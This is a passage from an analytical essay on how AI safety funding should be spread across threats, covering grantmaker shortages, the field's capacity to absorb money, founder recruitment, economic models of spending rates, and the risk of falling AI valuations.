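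I doubt many threats are like this. Persuading hospitals to prepare for cyberattacks doesn't get three times as expensive whenever AI companies build a larger model, although the attacks may get worse. The concern applies mainly to technical work on the most advanced systems, for which Resolution's $160m grant was meant to provide both compute and a critical mass of researchers.

AI systems that do research could lower the most efficient size. If five people using AI agents can write the code, run the experiments and check the results that used to take fifty people, a small group can work on a threat that was previously too expensive for it. In the six-threat example, halving the most efficient size halves the break-even. AI agents would save less money than labor, because they need compute, and someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running and whether to believe the results.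 But if people are scarcer than money, it is well worth spending money on compute to need fewer people.

### Money waiting for grantmakers

Grantmakers look for promising projects, judge them and recommend how much to give. Julian Hazell, who had just left that job at Coefficient Giving, estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide did it full-time for AI safety. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including programme leaders and advisers raises the number to perhaps 70 to 90. Dividing the $1.8bn among 30 to 60 people gives each of them $30m to $60m to allocate in a year.

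Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, expected a new grantmaker there to move more than $30m in the first year, and plausibly more than $100m (lukeprog, 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). If Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, the money will usually "just sit in an account for another year". Other major funders have told 80,000 Hours that they are also short of staff. The funders and 80,000 Hours all have reasons to emphasise the shortage, because the funders are recruiting and Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder.

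The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found the shortage hard to understand. Alexander could name five organisations that could each use another $10m, and pointed out that the fund's temporary recommenders direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Alexander asked why, if they do it well, Coefficient Giving can't do the same. Muehlhauser replied that such organisations may want money from other funders so that they don't depend on one, may have uses for it that are good but not good enough, or may be waiting in Coefficient Giving's queue. Muehlhauser also expected the new staff to spend most of their time working out what is missing and finding someone to build it, which takes far longer than reviewing an application.

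Alexander's examples suggest that Coefficient Giving could spend somewhat faster by lowering its standards for evidence. But five grants of $10m would make up a twentieth of what it plans to spend in 2026. Coefficient Giving has already cut steps from its grantmaking process, and typical grants now need approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10m for him to start an institute.

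Marcus Abramovitch, another critic, compared the number of grantmakers with the number of people they might fund. Extrapolating from the counts for 2022 and 2025, Abramovitch estimated that the field had about 1,400 people. With 50 grantmakers, that is 28 people each, or about three organisations of average size, which didn't seem like too much work. Many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and don't need grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the comparison should use the number of people who *could* work on AI safety if funded.

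That is a better comparison for a field that wants to grow, but it doesn't settle whether the next capable person should become a grantmaker. As Abramovitch pointed out, if there is plenty of money and few good projects, perhaps some grantmakers should leave and start projects. The answer depends on how many founders a grantmaker can find who wouldn't otherwise have started anything.

### Does a new grantmaker open a new area?

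Mendel (2025), in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, argues that grantmakers write calls for proposals and persuade researchers to attempt more ambitious projects, as well as making slightly better choices among applications. One researcher asked Mendel for $10,000 of compute and, after several conversations, received $1m to start a much larger project, which became a company that checks software mathematically.

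Mendel's team tripled its headcount in a year and roughly tripled its grants. The team thought its impact per dollar had stayed about the same. A colleague added that new grantmakers take on areas the team would otherwise neglect. Mendel knew interpretability and theory better than the colleague did, so the team could find more projects in those areas and judge them faster.

If this is right, returns to grantmakers have not yet started to diminish. The evidence is thin, though, because the team had only three grant investigators, its members were judging their own grants, and most of those grants were too recent to have shown results.

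The claim also complicates the dilution argument, because an area that no grantmaker understands may get almost nothing even when there is money for it. Each threat therefore needs a minimum number of grantmakers as well as a minimum amount of money, though that number may be only one or two. Splitting 50 grantmakers evenly over 24 threats would give each threat about two, which seems just about enough if each of them could learn the subject. But opening a new area helps only if there are researchers to work in it, and if they all come from existing efforts, the same people are spread more thinly.

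### Absorptive capacity

A field's absorptive capacity is how much new money it can spend well in a given period. In AI safety, funding has grown much faster than the workforce. Between 2025 and 2026, funding rose from about $550m to $1.8bn, while the headcount rose from 1,100 to 1,400 by Abramovitch's extrapolation. Funding per person therefore rose from $500,000 to about $1.3m. The real figures are uncertain, because the headcount is probably too low, some of the money will be spent in later years, and companies pay many of the people. But these errors would have to be very large for the workforce to have grown as fast as funding.

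The break-even test should use the scarcest resource, which here is people. With 1,400 people, funding all 24 threats is best only if the most efficient size is about 60 people or fewer per threat. The limit was 47 the year before, so the extra $1.25bn has hardly helped on this measure.

The shortage may be worse among people who can lead. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient Giving can take on graduates as grantmakers, but only so many before it needs more experienced managers, and Hazell agreed that senior people were much scarcer. If the six-threat example had 30 senior researchers to divide instead of $30m, and an effort achieved the most per senior researcher when it had ten, three efforts with ten each would still achieve more than six with five each. Doubling or tripling every budget would not change this if there were still only 30 senior researchers.

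Time also limits how much funding the field can absorb. Suppose an organisation starts with ten experienced people, each of whom can supervise four newcomers, and newcomers need two years before they can supervise anyone. It can have 50 people at first and 250 two years later, but no grant can get it to 250 at the start. This supports Coefficient Giving's argument that money is worth more today than in two years, since organisations need time to hire and plan. It also means that people who expect dangerous AI within two years should judge whether effort is spread too thin mainly by the people already in the field.

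Money can still bring more talent into the field, though slowly. Training programmes add new people, and higher salaries can attract engineers who would otherwise work on something else. But if two safety organisations raise their salary offers to compete for the same researcher, the field spends more without gaining anyone.

### Founders for problems nobody owns

Coefficient Giving calls talent the bottleneck, and Project Tailwind, its call for founders, is an attempt to find more leaders. Coefficient Giving says AI lacks equivalents of aviation's accident investigators, medicine's trial regulators and finance's independent auditors. It also offers a bounty for referring successful founders, runs a talent scout programme and holds pitch days.

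Coefficient Giving is adding new efforts to a field that is short of people, which seems to be what the dilution argument warns against, but two parts of its approach may reduce the problem. It is now willing to give a new organisation a lot of money at the start when it is confident in the team, so the organisation needn't spend years below its minimum size. It also hopes to recruit people from outside the independent safety field, especially staff at the leading AI companies. An engineer who leaves a company's product team to found an auditing organisation adds to the total safety effort. If that engineer was already on the company's safety team, the gain is smaller and could be negative.

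Finding a founder and persuading them to build something takes much more staff time than reviewing applications or renewing old grants, according to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a recruitment post for the programme's predecessor efforts. Coefficient Giving closed one open call for proposals to make time for this work. Because the search for founders and other grantmaking both need the time of the same few grantmakers, I expect the search's success to depend more on how good the founders are than on how many unowned problems it covers.

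The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is also spreading its money deliberately. Its resilience programme covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, AI model safety and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba, who leads it, writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on technical alignment, but now considers alignment only part of the problem. The foundation was finalising more than $130m in first grants when it announced the programme. It expects to invest more than $1bn over the next year, but that total covers several programmes. It has also promised $25bn to resilience and medical research combined, without giving a date.

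An even split of the $130m would give each area about $32m. That could be plenty for research on young people but far too little to secure the computers of every small hospital, so helping organisations that can't afford their own cyberdefence could take much more than a quarter of the money. Whether a $32m grant is below the minimum size also depends on other funders. It can't be in an area where others already spend $100m, but it might be in an area with no other funding. The funder bulletin lists only two staff for the foundation's AI safety work, against 70 at Coefficient Giving, so staffing may limit this programme well before money does.

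### Two models of how much to spend

In 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a model of how quickly the field should spend its capital. In it, a single funder divides money each year among research, influence over AI developers, and saving. Research and influence accumulate into what they call preparedness, and the chance that advanced AI goes well is an S-shaped function of the level of preparedness when that AI arrives.

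The model therefore has both increasing and diminishing returns. Within a year, returns to spending diminish sharply. The speed of research progress grows as spending to the power of 0.3, so doubling the money raises it by only 23%, and the field's growth from $550m to $1.8bn would raise it by about 43%. (Karnofsky's guess implies the same power.) But the S-shaped curve means that accumulated progress may achieve little until there is enough of it.

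Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend 5% to 35% of their capital each year, depending on how soon advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3%. They also found that a rich funder should spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve, while a poor one should save until it can reach it. This is the dilution argument applied to spending over time instead of across threats.

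The exact percentages aren't very reliable. One reviewer thought the approach was broadly right but found errors large enough to undermine the numbers, including a result that seemed to depend on the units of money. Cook replied that this last error didn't affect the main results, which leave out the part of the model where it occurred. The more relevant weakness today is that the model assumes returns to spending stay the same from year to year. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that real funders had too few people to vet projects and too few projects that could use a lot of money, and a reader suggested that funders might already be supporting every worthwhile project they could find. In that case, funders couldn't spend 35% of their capital a year well, even if they had good reasons to hurry.

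In 2025 the economist Charles Jones examined how much a whole society should spend on reducing AI risk. American policymakers commonly value preventing one death at about $10m. By that standard, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person. Jones concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year could be justified, even without counting any benefit to future generations.

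In the United States, 1% of GDP is about $300bn a year, more than 150 times the field's 2026 funding. Jones assumes that extra spending reduces the risk by less and less, with no minimum below which it fails, so the model can't show whether to concentrate a small budget. The model also focuses more on the value of a solution than on the field's ability to produce one. Divided among today's 1,400 people, $300bn would be over $200m each. The model is a strong argument for building a much larger field, and perhaps for spending on things that need fewer specialists, such as air filters and vaccine factories, but it doesn't show that the existing field could absorb the money.

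### If AI valuations fall

Much of the field's money depends on AI wealth, which can change quickly. Faisal reports that Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading and fell 13% on the second. A swing of that size matters little to a donor who can't sell until spring, but a long slump would matter.

Suppose an efficient effort costs $100m and the field has $600m. Funders should then support efforts on all six threats, and each effort removes half of its threat, for a total reduction of 3.0. Then valuations fall and the budget drops to $300m. If funders cut every effort by half, the easiest option to agree on, the total falls to 1.2. If they keep three efforts at full size and close the others, it falls only to 1.5. The staff of the three closed efforts would have done nothing wrong, and they and their supporters would probably fight to keep the efforts open, as happened with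 the Manhattan Project's centrifuges.

Funders can reduce this risk while prices are high by selling shares and holding the cash, or by paying for several years of work in advance. Coefficient Giving may be doing the latter with its commitments to Redwood and Epoch AI, if the money arrives up front. In this example, a reserve of $300m would keep all six efforts at full size for one bad year. After that, the funders would have to choose which three to keep, and they would choose better if they had ranked the six before the money ran short.
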